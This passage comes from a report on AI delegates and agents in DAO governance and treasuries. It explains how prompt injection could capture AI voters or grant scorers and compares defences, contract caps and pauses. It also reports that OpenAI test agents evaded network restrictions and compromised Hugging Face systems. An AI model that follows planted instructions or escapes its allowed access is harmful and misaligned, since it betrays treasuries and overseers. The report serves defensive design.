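NEAR's published plans for 2026 do not include the second stage or set a date for it. House of Stake, the body in which NEAR token holders vote, does not mention AI delegates in its priorities for April to December. It will concentrate on economic policy and test a faster process for proposals. NEAR Foundation's *Governance Public Roadmap* lists work for each quarter, such as making delegation easier, but does not mention AI delegates either. Their absence does not mean the stage has been cancelled, and Shreves still considers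 House of Stake a credible experiment in introducing AI gradually.

House of Stake has also found less demand for delegates, including human ones, than it expected. By 23 March 2026, 425 addresses had locked up NEAR tokens to obtain votes. Only 139, about a third, delegated to another address, and 56 chose a delegate that House of Stake had formally endorsed. Most of the delegation followed existing relationships. House of Stake has paused the endorsed delegate role. An AI delegate would face the same reluctance, at least among holders who care enough to lock their tokens. These figures don't cover the larger number who never take part.

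Money has been a problem too. x23.ai, which summarised proposals and tracked delegates for 29 DAOs, closed in September 2025 because it wanted a business with better economics. Shreves counts MetaDAO, which decides through prediction markets instead of ordinary votes, among the few projects with a steady income.

### Capturing people and capturing models

An attacker who wanted 7 million votes on Arbitrum in early 2025 could have bought the tokens for about $3.5 million, at Event Horizon's price of 50 cents each, and recovered some of that by selling them afterwards. If an AI delegate holds the 7 million votes, the attacker can try to inject an instruction for perhaps a few dollars, and try again if it fails. LobbyFi's offer shows that renting human votes can be cheap too, but the human seller at least knows that somebody is paying for the vote and can refuse.

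AI voters can therefore make a takeover either harder or easier. Suppose human voters hold 15% of the supply and all oppose the attacker, while AI delegates hold another 10%. If the AI delegates also oppose him, he needs just over 25% of the supply to win. If he captures them, their votes count for him, and he needs only a little over 5%. If the AI delegates held more than the human voters, he could win without owning any tokens, as long as his proposal met the quorum.

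An attacker could plausibly capture all the AI voters at once if they run on the same model. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative* reports that different instructions produced only subtle differences between agents and that real variety required further training. This weakens the team's claim that 1,000 agents that represent their owners with 95% accuracy are clearly better than ten people voting for themselves. Suppose 520 owners favour a proposal and 480 oppose it. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of voting wrongly, the expected count is 518 to 482, and the proposal should pass comfortably. If the errors instead come from a planted text that turns 5% of the supporters' agents against the proposal, the count becomes 494 to 506 and the proposal fails.

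Human voters are hardly independent either, as the studies of herding and of authors' influence show. But a respected delegate whom voters follow is a known person whom others can question and who has a reputation to lose, whereas agents that read the same forum can all follow a stranger who has just joined.

Speed has limited benefit for the DAO. Event Horizon said its agents could complete a vote in minutes, but Arbitrum keeps voting open for fourteen days regardless. Fast reading helps mainly at the start, when a warning about a bad proposal gives people time to organise. An attacker gains more from speed near the end, when he can add a persuasive post just before the agents vote and leave nobody time to respond. Event Horizon's 24-hour gap before the DAO's deadline gave its committee a chance to catch this, if the committee was watching. Bribing human voters one by one takes longer, although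 a market such as LobbyFi removes much of the delay.

After a bad vote, an AI can be easier to investigate than a person. If the operator has kept complete logs, investigators can find the planted text, rerun the model on it and see whether the vote changes. They cannot do that with a bribed delegate, and a private bribe may leave no trace. Agents' written reasons are much weaker evidence, because a model that has followed an injected instruction can still produce a plausible justification. Event Horizon had not published its agents' reasons, so outsiders had to rely on the company for an explanation.

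Delegates also disagreed about whether an AI can be held responsible. One who opposed Event Horizon's plans wrote that a person can make mistakes but is responsible for them. That is true of a delegate who votes under a known name, but much less true of the Build Finance attacker, whom nobody identified. The team that runs an AI delegate is responsible for it. The Arbitrum DAO enforced that responsibility by withdrawing almost all of Event Horizon's votes within two weeks of L2BEAT's proposal. It could do this because it still owned the tokens that the votes came from, but it has no such power over a person who has bought their votes.

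## Can the model be shielded from injected instructions?

At least one Arbitrum delegate turned against Event Horizon's agents partly because he thought they were too easy to fool. Developers can make a model harder to fool by warning it about outside text, training it to resist, or filtering what it reads. They can also assume that somebody will fool it and design the surrounding software so that this does little harm. Only such designs offer any guarantee, and they protect payments much better than they protect judgements about who deserves money.

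### Markers, training and filters

The easiest defence to add is to mark outside text, which researchers call spotlighting. The developer tells the model that anything between two chosen symbols is outside text and that it must not follow instructions there. The software then wraps every document or web page in those symbols. Another method, sandwiching, repeats the user's task after each piece of outside text. Neither method needs further training or a second model, as *RAISED* (2026) explains, though sandwiching makes the input longer.

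Both methods leave the decision to the model, so neither guarantees protection. *AgentShield* (2026) reports that spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5 by about half in its original tests. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) reports a smaller reduction on the two open models in the table below. The columns for completed tasks cover runs without an attack.

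| Defence | gpt-oss-120b: attacks that worked | gpt-oss-120b: tasks completed | Qwen3-32B: attacks that worked | Qwen3-32B: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 62% | 30% | 84% |
| Spotlighting | 23% | 70% | 25% | 80% |
| Sandwiching | 15% | 69% | 17% | 77% |
| Injection detector | 4% | 39% | 6% | 37% |
| Restricting tools | 6% | 65% | 8% | 72% |
| Parsing tool results, then checking | 0.5% | 48% | 0.1% | 45% |

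Spotlighting also assumes that planted text looks different from the document around it. *PARSE* (2026) points out that spotlighting gives the model no signal when an injection imitates ordinary professional content. In a grant application, an injection could easily pass as one of the usual claims about eligibility or past funding.

Training can teach a model to treat marked text differently. *LTBD* (2026) trains the markers themselves. Their effect comes from numbers inside the model, so an attacker can't reproduce it by typing the same characters. In its tests, even the most successful of five kinds of forged marker gave an attacker almost no advantage over a plain injection. But the training had included the same five kinds, so the result doesn't show how well the markers would work against a new kind. Patlan and colleagues' training against false memories has the same limitation.

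AI companies test their defenses by attacking their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that OpenAI can fix them before criminals use them. These fixes make attacks less likely to succeed, but criminals may still find one that the automated attacker missed.

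Filters inspect text before the model reads it. In the table, the detector stopped most attacks, but with it in place Qwen3-32B completed fewer than half as many tasks. Filters can also fail on unfamiliar languages. *AgentShield* tested two off-the-shelf detectors on 284 attacks and 177 harmless prompts in several languages, and both did very badly outside English. This would be a serious problem for a DAO that takes applications worldwide. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still because, as David C warns, an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

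Combining these defences makes attacks harder but doesn't guarantee that they will fail. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites research in which attackers got past twelve recent defences, including spotlighting, by adapting their attacks to each one.

A different kind of defence restricts the model's tools. The model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and the software disables the rest. Injected instructions to use a disabled tool then have no effect. This stopped most attacks on gpt-oss-120b without reducing the number of tasks it completed. It would do less for a treasury agent, which always needs its payment tool, so that tool can't be disabled.

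### Designs that assume the model will be deceived

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan, three American universities and elsewhere, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component. Operating systems already treat programs this way. They block a program from reading files it has no permission to read, whether or not it is malicious. The paper proposes three mechanisms for agents and acknowledges unsolved problems with each.

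Computer processors can prevent a program from both writing to and executing the same region of memory, which stops many attacks that smuggle in commands as data. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, and the paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a separation that depends on the model. Even perfect separation would not protect the model from false data, such as the fake bridge in Ghosh's test.

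Under **least privilege**, the agent gets only the permissions its current task requires, and software outside the model checks every action against a written policy. This policy is hard to write. A phone app can have fixed permissions because it does a fixed job, but an agent is given its job in ordinary language, and the job may change along the way. A rule such as "Pay this address no more than $18,000" is easy to put into code, but "Do not fund poor work" requires somebody to judge what counts as poor. A second model could make that judgement, but an attacker could deceive it as well.

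**Information flow control** labels each piece of data with its origin, tracks the labels as the data moves, and blocks forbidden uses. For example, it might block a payment to an address that came from a stranger's email. But when a model reads several sources at once, nobody can tell which of them shaped its answer, so to be safe the answer has to carry all their labels. If one model reads the DAO's rules, its address book and a stranger's application together, everything it writes counts as untrusted.

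The paper cites eleven real attacks as evidence, all of which involved data flowing where it should not. In one, an instruction hidden in a code file made the coding agent Claude Code read secret keys and send them out through the network command "ping". Claude Code needed human approval for many commands that could contact unknown computers, but its developers had overlooked ping.

A capable agent might also find gaps like this without an attacker's help. During internal OpenAI tests with some safeguards switched off, agents got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software, then compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The paper argues that the restrictions failed because they did not cover every route out, which is a reason to build them better. That is fair, but it shows how much the guarantee depends on the builders covering every route.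 In the theft from Grok's wallet, the overlooked route was a public reply on X.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a quicker test. It lists three properties that an agent may have:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Without human approval or an equally reliable check, an agent should have no more than two of three capabilities in one session: reading untrusted text, controlling valuable assets and sending payments. A grants agent with a wallet has all three, since the applications it reads come from strangers. A DAO could remove the first by letting the agent read only vetted text, the second by giving it worthless tokens on a test network, or the third by having a person approve each payment.

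The rule builds on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", a combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication that lets an attacker steal secrets. A DAO whose records are all public might have no secrets to steal and still lose its treasury. Meta's wording covers that case because it includes sensitive systems, and a wallet is one.

Meta acknowledges that people may approve a warning without reading it, and that the rule does not prevent less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. In a grants programme, however, that misinformation can be an inflated score that is worth money, so an agent that only recommends scores can satisfy the rule and still be worth attacking.

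David C reports an even shorter rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. A grant applicant cannot spend the treasury's money, so the model that reads her application should not be able to either. This leaves open how a payment can depend on a document that the paying agent must not read.

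### A treasury payment, step by step

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, divides the work between a model that plans without ever seeing outside text and a second model that reads outside text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together.

Suppose a DAO has hired a firm for $18,000 to audit its contracts, and the grants committee asks its agent to pay the firm if the invoice matches the agreement. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the invoice to send the money to another address.

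1. The planning model reads the committee's request and a list of available tools. It writes a short program that looks up the firm's address and agreed fee in the DAO's own records, fetches the invoice, finds the amount on it, and pays the agreed fee if the two amounts match.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the invoice and labels its contents as untrusted.
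3. The reading model receives the invoice with a request for one number. It may be deceived by the hidden instruction, but it can't call the wallet or write to the planning model. Whatever it returns, the interpreter accepts only a number.
4. The interpreter compares the number with the agreed fee.
5. Before paying, the interpreter runs a policy check on the payment. The address and the amount both came from the DAO's records, so the check allows it.

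The attacker's address never enters the payment. If the planning model had taken the address from the invoice, a check of its label would have caught the mistake. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a recipient's address taken from an email stays marked as untrusted wherever the program uses it. An ordinary agent couldn't use such a check, because everything it writes after reading the email would be untrusted, so the check would always fail.

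Nikolaou and colleagues write one such policy as a formula:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

On every path through the program, any call that sends money must use a recipient and an amount that did not come from an untrusted source. CaMeL checks its policies when the program is about to use a tool. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before it starts. If some path would break the policy, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to write a better program. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe programs. Algithami proposes a standard record of such policy decisions, which would let a DAO's members audit why a payment went through.

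An attacker can still influence step 4. If the invoice is for the wrong amount, a planted instruction could make the reading model return the agreed figure, and the firm would still get its $18,000. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, because the attacker cannot add a step to the program but can choose between its existing branches. In the paper's tests, a false cookie notice inside an advertisement sent an agent to the attacker's website, because the program had a step for dismissing cookie notices. The DAO is much less exposed, since the invoice can at worst make it pay the right firm the agreed fee when it should have withheld payment.

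This guarantee depends on who can edit the DAO's records. If contractors can edit their own entries in the address book, the address in step 1 is no more trustworthy than the invoice. Dongol gives the example of a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders, the weakness that Miyamura's attack on ChatGPT exploited. A malicious router could also alter the program on its way from the planning model to the interpreter.

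Some legitimate payments will fail the check, as when a firm changes its address. A person can then approve the payment, but a safe approval for a treasury names the exact recipient and amount instead of allowing any one payment. Dongol describes an agent that needs its user's approval to send each message. If the approval covers the next message whatever it contains, an injected instruction can make the agent use it to send private data, and the software then refuses the message that the user meant to approve.

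Dongol has machine-checked proofs for designs like these. One theorem covers an agent that permanently loses every tool an injection could call, no later than when it first reads untrusted text. However the model interprets that text, an injection then can't help an attacker learn a secret that the agent's normal work couldn't already have revealed. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model's timing doesn't depend on the secrets. It covers only leaks. Dongol explicitly excludes attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, which is how most thieves would steal from a treasury, so a DAO can't yet cite this theorem as evidence that its money is safe.

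CaMeL's protection makes agents somewhat less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was far more secure than spotlighting, sandwiching or restricting tools on a standard benchmark, with a fairly modest loss in completed tasks. The loss is greater when the planner can't predict what it will find. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Their programs needed about 41 tool calls each, compared with about five on the standard benchmark. Paying an invoice is much closer to the benchmark tasks.

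### Why a grant decision is different

The payment was safe because the DAO already knew whom to pay and how much. The design could therefore prevent the invoice from affecting the recipient or the amount, and let it affect only a yes-or-no decision.

A grant decision cannot work like this, because an application has to influence the award to be of any use. If changing an application could never change the award, the applicant could not manipulate the decision, but the DAO would not be assessing applications at all. An applicant can exploit whatever influence the application has, and a designer can only limit that influence.

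Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, show how to limit the influence of injected instructions on an assistant that ranks résumés, a task very similar to ranking grant applications. If one model reads all the résumés together, a candidate can plant an instruction to rank her first or to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. In the safer design, a separate copy of the model reads each résumé and returns only a score or a few predefined facts, such as years of experience. Ordinary code then ranks the candidates.

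An injection in a résumé can still raise that candidate's score, but it can't lower her rivals' scores, because the copy of the model that reads her résumé never sees theirs. It can't reach the ranking code either, because the code receives only numerical scores, which can't carry instructions. The protection ends if the assistant gives the best résumés to a single model to summarise, since that model reads text from several candidates. A grants programme that wants a written comparison of its finalists would have the same problem.

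Asking the model for facts instead of an overall score reduces the influence of injected instructions a little further, because somebody can check a fact. The model could be tricked into reporting ten years of experience when the résumé lists two, but a reader can spot the error if the model also has to cite the passage it relied on. Qualities such as originality are harder to check, and they are often the reason for having a model read the application.

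### What a bounded score achieves

Suppose 100 applicants share $1 million in proportion to scores from 0 to 10. A separate copy of the model scores each application, and ordinary code divides the money. If all the applicants are honest, each scores 5 and gets $10,000.

One applicant now plants an instruction that forces the model to score her 10. The scores add up to 99 × 5 + 10 = 505, so she gets 10/505 of the money, or about $19,800, and each of the others loses about $99. If the model could set payouts freely, the same injection might have taken the whole million.

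Fake applicants are more dangerous. Suppose an attacker adds 20 of them to the 100 honest ones and forces a score of 10 for each. The scores then total 500 + 200 = 700, so the attacker gets 200/700 of the money, or about $286,000. In general, *k* fake applicants who score 10 take a share of *k*/(50 + *k*), so 50 of them would take half the money.

| Attack | Attacker receives | Each honest applicant receives |
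|---|---|---|
| None | – | $10,000 |
| One real applicant forces a 10 | $19,802 | $9,901 |
| 20 fake applicants score an ordinary 5 | $166,667 | $8,333 |
| 20 fake applicants force a 10 | $285,714 | $7,143 |

The third row involves no injection. If the attacker can produce 20 applications as good as the honest ones, which is easy with a language model, he takes $167,000 even from a programme whose model is perfectly resistant to injection. Forcing the scores adds another $119,000. In this example, a DAO that checked identities but used a model vulnerable to injection would lose far less to a single attacker than one with a perfectly resistant model and no identity checks.

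A small application fee would not keep out fake applicants. With 19 already in the round, a twentieth still brings in about $10,350, so creating one is profitable unless a convincing identity costs more than that. The identity check also has to be reliable, since somebody used false identities to get past Event Horizon's. Even a reliable check would not stop 20 real people who agree to cheat together.

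One cheating applicant could also gain more than the bound suggests, because the gain depends on the other scores and the payment rule. If a strict model gave honest applicants an average of 2, a forced 10 would be worth about $48,000. If the programme paid $50,000 to each of the 20 highest scorers instead of sharing the money in proportion to scores, a forced 10 would take an applicant from nothing to $50,000. Proportional sharing limits the gain because a higher score brings only somewhat more money.

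The DAO could limit the model's influence further by allowing only scores from 4 to 6. An applicant who forced the top score would then get just under $12,000, less than $2,000 more than an honest applicant would. But the best project in the round could never get more than one and a half times as much as the worst. A narrow enough range would prevent harm only by removing the model's influence entirely, leaving the DAO to divide the money equally.

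### Will better models make injection rare enough?

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used security guidance, regards prompt injection as a structural problem. Its June 2026 report on agents attributes injection to the lack of a boundary between instructions and data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). OWASP links injection to six of its ten categories of risk for agents. In August it ranked injection first among the risks to language model applications for the third year in a row, although SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* describes the number of recorded incidents as relatively low.

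The low number can support the opposite view, that injection is a flaw good engineering will make rare. OpenAI's view falls in between. In December 2025 it wrote that injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). People still use email and bank accounts despite scams. OpenAI expects fast detection and repair to keep reducing the real risk, according to the next part of its statement, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*.

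The measured rates are a good argument for optimism. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* claims that attackers of language models always seem to succeed without much more effort than before. That is hard to reconcile with the result for Claude Opus 5, against which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded only 2% of the time. Safer designs also lose less usefulness when the models are better. Foerster and colleagues found that the quality of the planning model largely determined how many tasks their system completed, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that CaMeL will lose less usefulness as planners improve.

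But a falling rate is consistent with OWASP's point that nothing in the model's construction keeps the rate at zero. OpenAI's own *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) reflects this by telling security teams to keep an agent's tasks within permitted bounds and warning that a valid login does not determine which actions the agent may take. Better models may also protect scoring less than they protect payments. Gal's rewording, for example, contained no instructions for a model to ignore.

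Whether injection is rare enough depends on how much one success costs. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt, each attempt on a sole allocator with $125 million would cost the DAO $250,000 on average, while each attempt to force a score in the $1 million round would cost the honest applicants about $20. The rate for scores is probably higher, but even at a hundred times 0.2%, an attempt would cost them under $2,000 on average, as long as each applicant was a real person who could apply only once.

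## Which limits in contract code cap the damage?

A DAO can cap the loss from one successful attack in advance by writing limits into the contract that holds its money. The contract doesn't interpret natural language, so even an attacker who fully controls the model can't push a payment past a limit. The attacker can still do anything the limits allow, which may be a lot.

In March 2026, Resolv, the issuer of a dollar-pegged token called USR, lost about $25 million because of a missing limit, in an attack that involved no AI. The attacker minted (created) 80 million unbacked USR, according to The Block's *Resolv's USR stablecoin depegs after attacker mints 80 million unbacked tokens*. OAK Research's *The Resolv USR hack curators face their responsibilities* explains that a single private key controlled minting and that the contract set no maximum. Shutting down the protocol required four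 signatures, which took time to collect. Resolv now plans minting caps, price checks and automated pauses, as Live Bitcoin News' *Inside Resolv's 25M Crypto Breach and the 80M USR Mint Attack* reports.

### Whom the agent may pay, and how much

An allowlist is a fixed list of permitted recipients, contracts or actions, and the contract code rejects any transaction outside it. It stops the simplest theft, a payment to the attacker's own address, but also blocks legitimate transactions that the list doesn't cover. In simulated tests by Ghosh, an allowlist rejected all ten legitimate trades on a sound but unlisted exchange pool.

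An allowlist of recipients is easy to write when a DAO pays known contractors. A grants programme pays people the DAO doesn't know yet, so someone has to add each winner to the list. If people do this, they are approving the grants themselves. Letting the model do it removes the list's protection, because an injected instruction could make the model add an attacker's address.

An attacker can try to get onto the list, perhaps by doing one small job well, or exploit something already on it. If the list includes an exchange, the attacker can buy just before the agent's large order pushes the price up and sell right after, which traders call a sandwich attack. If it includes a contract with replaceable code, the contract's owner can swap in code that steals funds.

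A cap on each payment stops one huge transfer but not a hundred small ones, so a DAO also needs a cap per period. Grants above the cap have to go to a vote, and a cap that suits an ordinary week will be too low when a funding round ends. An attacker can still take the full allowance every period until somebody stops him. He may also find a gap in how the contract counts spending. On Ethereum, a token holder can approve another address to withdraw tokens later, and a cap that counts only transfers would miss the approval because it moves no tokens. Caps on individual agents can also understate the total at risk, since ten agents capped at $50,000 each can together spend $500,000.

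### A $10 million treasury

Suppose a DAO has $10 million and lets an agent pay out up to $50,000 a week. If an attacker hijacks the agent and nobody notices for four weeks, the attacker can take at most 4 × $50,000 = $200,000, or 2% of the treasury. This assumes the cap covers any seven consecutive days. If the allowance resets every Monday, a four-week hijack that starts midweek runs through five calendar weeks, and the attacker can take $250,000.

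If every payment also waits a few days, and a committee vetoes 80% of the bad ones in that time, the expected loss falls to 20% of $200,000, or $40,000. The maximum loss is still $200,000.

The DAO's risk depends on why the committee misses the other 20% of payments. If the committee has an independent 80% chance of catching each payment, and the attacker makes four weekly payments of $50,000, all four get through in only one case in 625 (0.2⁴). The committee would probably switch the agent off after catching the first, which cuts the expected loss to $50,000 × (0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + 0.2⁴), or $12,480. If instead the committee catches every payment while it is working but takes one month in five off, the DAO has a one in five chance of losing the whole $200,000.

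An attack is profitable on average when

p × (1 − v) × M > k

Here *p* is the chance that an attempt hijacks the agent, *v* is the share of bad payments that the committee cancels, and *k* is the cost of an attempt, including any penalty the attacker expects. *M* is the most the attacker can take, which is the smaller of the whole treasury and the cap multiplied by the number of periods before discovery. If each attempt costs $100, the break-even points are as follows.

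| Limits in force | Expected gain from a successful hijack | Break-even chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Weekly cap | $200,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Weekly cap and 80% veto | $40,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Weekly cap and 80% veto, with the agent switched off after the first catch | $12,480 | 1 in 125 |

Attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a measured success rate of 0.2%, or one in 500. At that rate, an attacker would profit from attacking the first two DAOs but lose money on the other two. If each attempt cost only $1, he would profit from attacking all four. A DAO therefore shouldn't rely on the cap to deter attackers, only to keep the amount they can steal from growing with the treasury.

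Caps also help most against the rare, huge losses that have done most of the harm. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examined 705 exploits and found 601 in which an emergency mechanism such as a pause could in theory have helped. Fewer than 50 of those 601 accounted for about 80% of the money lost.

### Delays, vetoes and pauses

A timelock protects treasury funds only if someone can cancel a payment during the delay. It also delays every legitimate payment, and whoever holds the veto can block payments they simply dislike. An attacker will try to make a malicious payment look routine, or queue it when the veto holders are busy.

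A DAO can reserve the delay for larger decisions. On Venus, a lending protocol, small changes to risk settings take effect immediately and larger ones wait in a timelock, according to the forum post *Risk Stewards*. An attacker could avoid the timelock by making a series of changes that each fall just under the threshold, so Venus also requires a minimum time between updates.

An emergency pause stops everything at once. In 52 incidents whose timing Elem and Talmon could verify, a fixed group of key holders typically contained the damage in about 30 minutes and an appointed council in 60 to 90. Votes took days or weeks. But key holders succeeded less often than councils, in 38.0% of cases against 54.4%. Votes scored 87.8%, but there were only five of them, and most were about recovering money afterward.

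Elem and Talmon express the choice between these arrangements as an expected cost:

standing cost + Σ P(event) × (time to contain × damage per unit of time + disruption)

A DAO loses trust by giving anybody the power to pause its contracts, even if no emergency ever comes. A cap of $50,000 a week limits the damage to an average of about $300 an hour, so it hardly matters whether a pause takes 30 minutes or 90, and the DAO can give the power to a slower body that its members trust more. Without a cap, even the fastest pause may be useless. On 1 April 2026, attackers drained about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, in 31 withdrawals over 12 minutes, or almost $24 million a minute, according to Halborn's *Explained The Drift Hack April 2026* (2026).

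Pausing an exchange leaves its users stuck, and an attacker may provoke pauses just to cause trouble. A grants agent can be paused with less harm because this only delays some payments, so a DAO can let one trusted person stop the agent and require several to restart it. Liqwid, another lending protocol, gave its core team a single-signature switch that can halt part of the system within 5 to 15 minutes if its price data fails.

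### Expiry, and powers the agent never gets

A weekly cap doesn't limit the total loss. Over a year, $50,000 a week adds up to $2.6 million, or 26% of the treasury in the example. If the agent's mandate expires after 13 weeks, the total is limited to $650,000 unless the DAO renews it. The DAO would have to vote every quarter to keep the agent running, and an attacker who stays quiet may benefit if members renew the mandate without thinking. Elem and Talmon describe the same tendency in governments, citing the state of emergency that Israel has renewed repeatedly since 1948.

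The power to stop the agent should not expire. In November 2025 an attacker exploited several pools at Balancer, the trading protocol. Balancer's team could pause each pool only for a fixed period, so that eventually nobody would control it. The team contained the loss in pools still within that period by pausing them, but it could not pause the older ones.

Some powers can override every other limit, as Drift's losses show. Drift's contract enforced withdrawal limits, but Garcia (2026) reports in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million from Solana* that the attackers had first taken over the administrative powers of its Security Council. Halborn explains that a few days earlier the council had removed its timelock and started allowing two of its five members to approve an action. The attackers listed a token called CVT as collateral at an artificial price of $1, raised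 the withdrawal limits, deposited hundreds of millions of CVT and took out real assets.

A cap doesn't limit an agent that can change it, upgrade the contract that contains it, transfer ownership of that contract, or edit the allowlist. A DAO has to keep these powers, preferably behind a long timelock. This slows every adjustment, including sensible ones. To change the limits, an attacker then has to win a governance vote or deceive the people who hold the keys.

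### Aave's risk stewards

Aave, a large lending protocol, has for years let "risk stewards" change the parameters that control liquidation without a vote by its DAO, within bounds that contracts enforce. People borrow on Aave against crypto collateral. Liquidation happens when a loan grows too large relative to its collateral, and the protocol lets others repay the debt and buy the collateral at a discount. The process has many parameters, and voting on each change would take too long.

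People make some of these changes by hand. For others, an algorithm run by the risk company Chaos Labs calculated new values, and software applied them. *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents* (an ARFC is a formal request for comments on Aave's forum) describes the design that the DAO backed in a November 2025 poll. A contract checks that each new value is within range and that enough time has passed since the last change. Each automated agent has permission to make only its own kind of change, and Aave's governance controls those permissions. A DAO could replace the algorithm with a language model and keep the same contract.

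*[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)* lists the limits on manual changes. The last column shows how far a hostile steward could move each number by making ten maximum changes in a row.

| Setting | Largest single change | Minimum wait | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on deposits or loans of an asset | 100% | 3 days | 1,024 times the original |
| Share of the collateral's value that people can borrow | 0.5 points | 3 days | 5 points |
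| Base interest rate | 1 point | 3 days | 10 points |
| Extra interest when most of a pool is on loan | 20 points | 3 days | 200 points |
| Price cap on staking tokens | 5% | 3 days | 63% higher |

Percentage limits compound, so a limit that looks strict for one change can permit a very large total change over a month. Short intervals between changes have a similar effect. On the Linea network, an automated agent used to be able to move the extra interest rate on ether by four points every eight hours, or 36 points in three days, while a person could move it by 20. The *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* cuts the agent's step to 1.5 points, or 13.5 in three days. Automation can also be restricted to fewer assets than people can adjust. For example, a proposal recorded by Goverland excludes assets that Aave has listed for less than 30 days from automatic cap changes.

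Strict limits can also block legitimate changes. In mid-2026 the risk firm LlamaRisk set many caps close to current use as a precaution, then found that the three-day wait between changes blocked increases when demand rose. LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment* proposed halving the wait for caps and interest rates. A cap could then double twenty times in 30 days, growing to about a million times its original size.

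On 10 March 2026, a newly deployed Aave agent's first update caused about $26 million of wrongful liquidations, with no attacker involved. The update concerned wstETH, a token that represents ether deposited to help run Ethereum. The deposit earns rewards, so each wstETH slowly becomes worth more ether. To stop anyone from inflating the token's price and borrowing against it, Aave caps the price at a reference price from a certain date plus growth at a fixed rate since then.

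Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* traces the error to a limit that applied to the reference price but not to its date. The reference price in the contract was 1.1572, and the agent tried to replace it with 1.2282, the correct figure for seven days earlier. The contract allowed a rise of only 3% every three days, so the price stopped at 1.1919, while the date changed to seven days earlier. The contract then added one week's growth to 1.1919 instead of 1.2282 and produced a cap of 1.1939, about 2.85% below the market.

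Aave valued wstETH at the cap, and 34 accounts that had borrowed close to their limits lost collateral. The liquidators made about 499 ETH. Rekt's *Aave* notes that the update went from submission to execution within one block, with no human review. Aave recovered 141.5 ETH for the borrowers, and Chaos Labs expected the DAO to pay up to 345 ETH more.

The agent had calculated the right values, but the 3% safety limit made the update harmful because it restricted one number and not the other. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* reports that the system had previously made 1,200 updates without incident, but that is little evidence about an agent that had never made an update before. Protos also describes a similar pricing error at Moonwell, a smaller lending protocol, which came from an update that an AI had helped to write and left Moonwell with $1.8 million in unpaid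 debt.

LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* argues that a simulation on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the error before execution. Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for the update but called the error an edge case, possible only because nobody had refreshed the reference price for over a year. It promised to check that no future update would set a cap below the current price plus expected growth. It was wary of a switch that would halt liquidations whenever the price dropped abnormally. The cap sometimes has to sit below the market price to reject a manipulated one.

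Chaos Labs left Aave that spring. Manual changes now need signatures from both Aave Labs and LlamaRisk, according to LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management*. According to LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update*, Aave's governance keeps ownership of one new automated system, an elected guardian committee administers the agent, and LlamaRisk's keys have no role.

### Checking the outcome

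Aave's contract checked the update's inputs but not the resulting price. A post-condition is a check inside a transaction that cancels the transaction if the outcome breaks a stated limit. Traders already use a simple one when they set the minimum amount they will accept from a swap. Ghosh's Proof-Gated Signing, published in September 2026, extends the idea to everything in a wallet. The agent proposes transactions but cannot sign them, because a separate program, the guard, holds the key.

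Suppose the agent wants to swap 10,000 USDC, a dollar-pegged token, for ether at $2,500. With the settings from Ghosh's tests, the process would run like this:

1. **Simulate.** The guard runs the swap on a copy of the blockchain and records every effect on the wallet. It loses 10,000 USDC and gains 3.98 ETH.
2. **Check the policy.** Payments to people may go only to listed payees, no untrusted contract may keep permission to withdraw tokens, and the wallet must still own its contracts. The loss may not exceed 3% of the value sent out, plus $25. A solver, which is a program that searches for counterexamples, tests this rule for all prices within 0.5% of the quoted ones. In the worst case, the loss is about $150 and the limit is $326.50, so the swap passes.
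3. **Compile post-conditions.** The guard sets limits for the real transaction. No more than 10,000 USDC may leave, and at least 99% of the simulated ether, or about 3.94 ETH, must arrive. The solver proves that any outcome inside these limits also satisfies the rule on losses. Here the worst permitted loss is about $249.
4. **Execute or cancel.** The wallet's contract makes the swap and checks the limits in a single transaction. If somebody has moved the price and only 3.7 ETH would arrive, the swap cancels and the wallet keeps its USDC.

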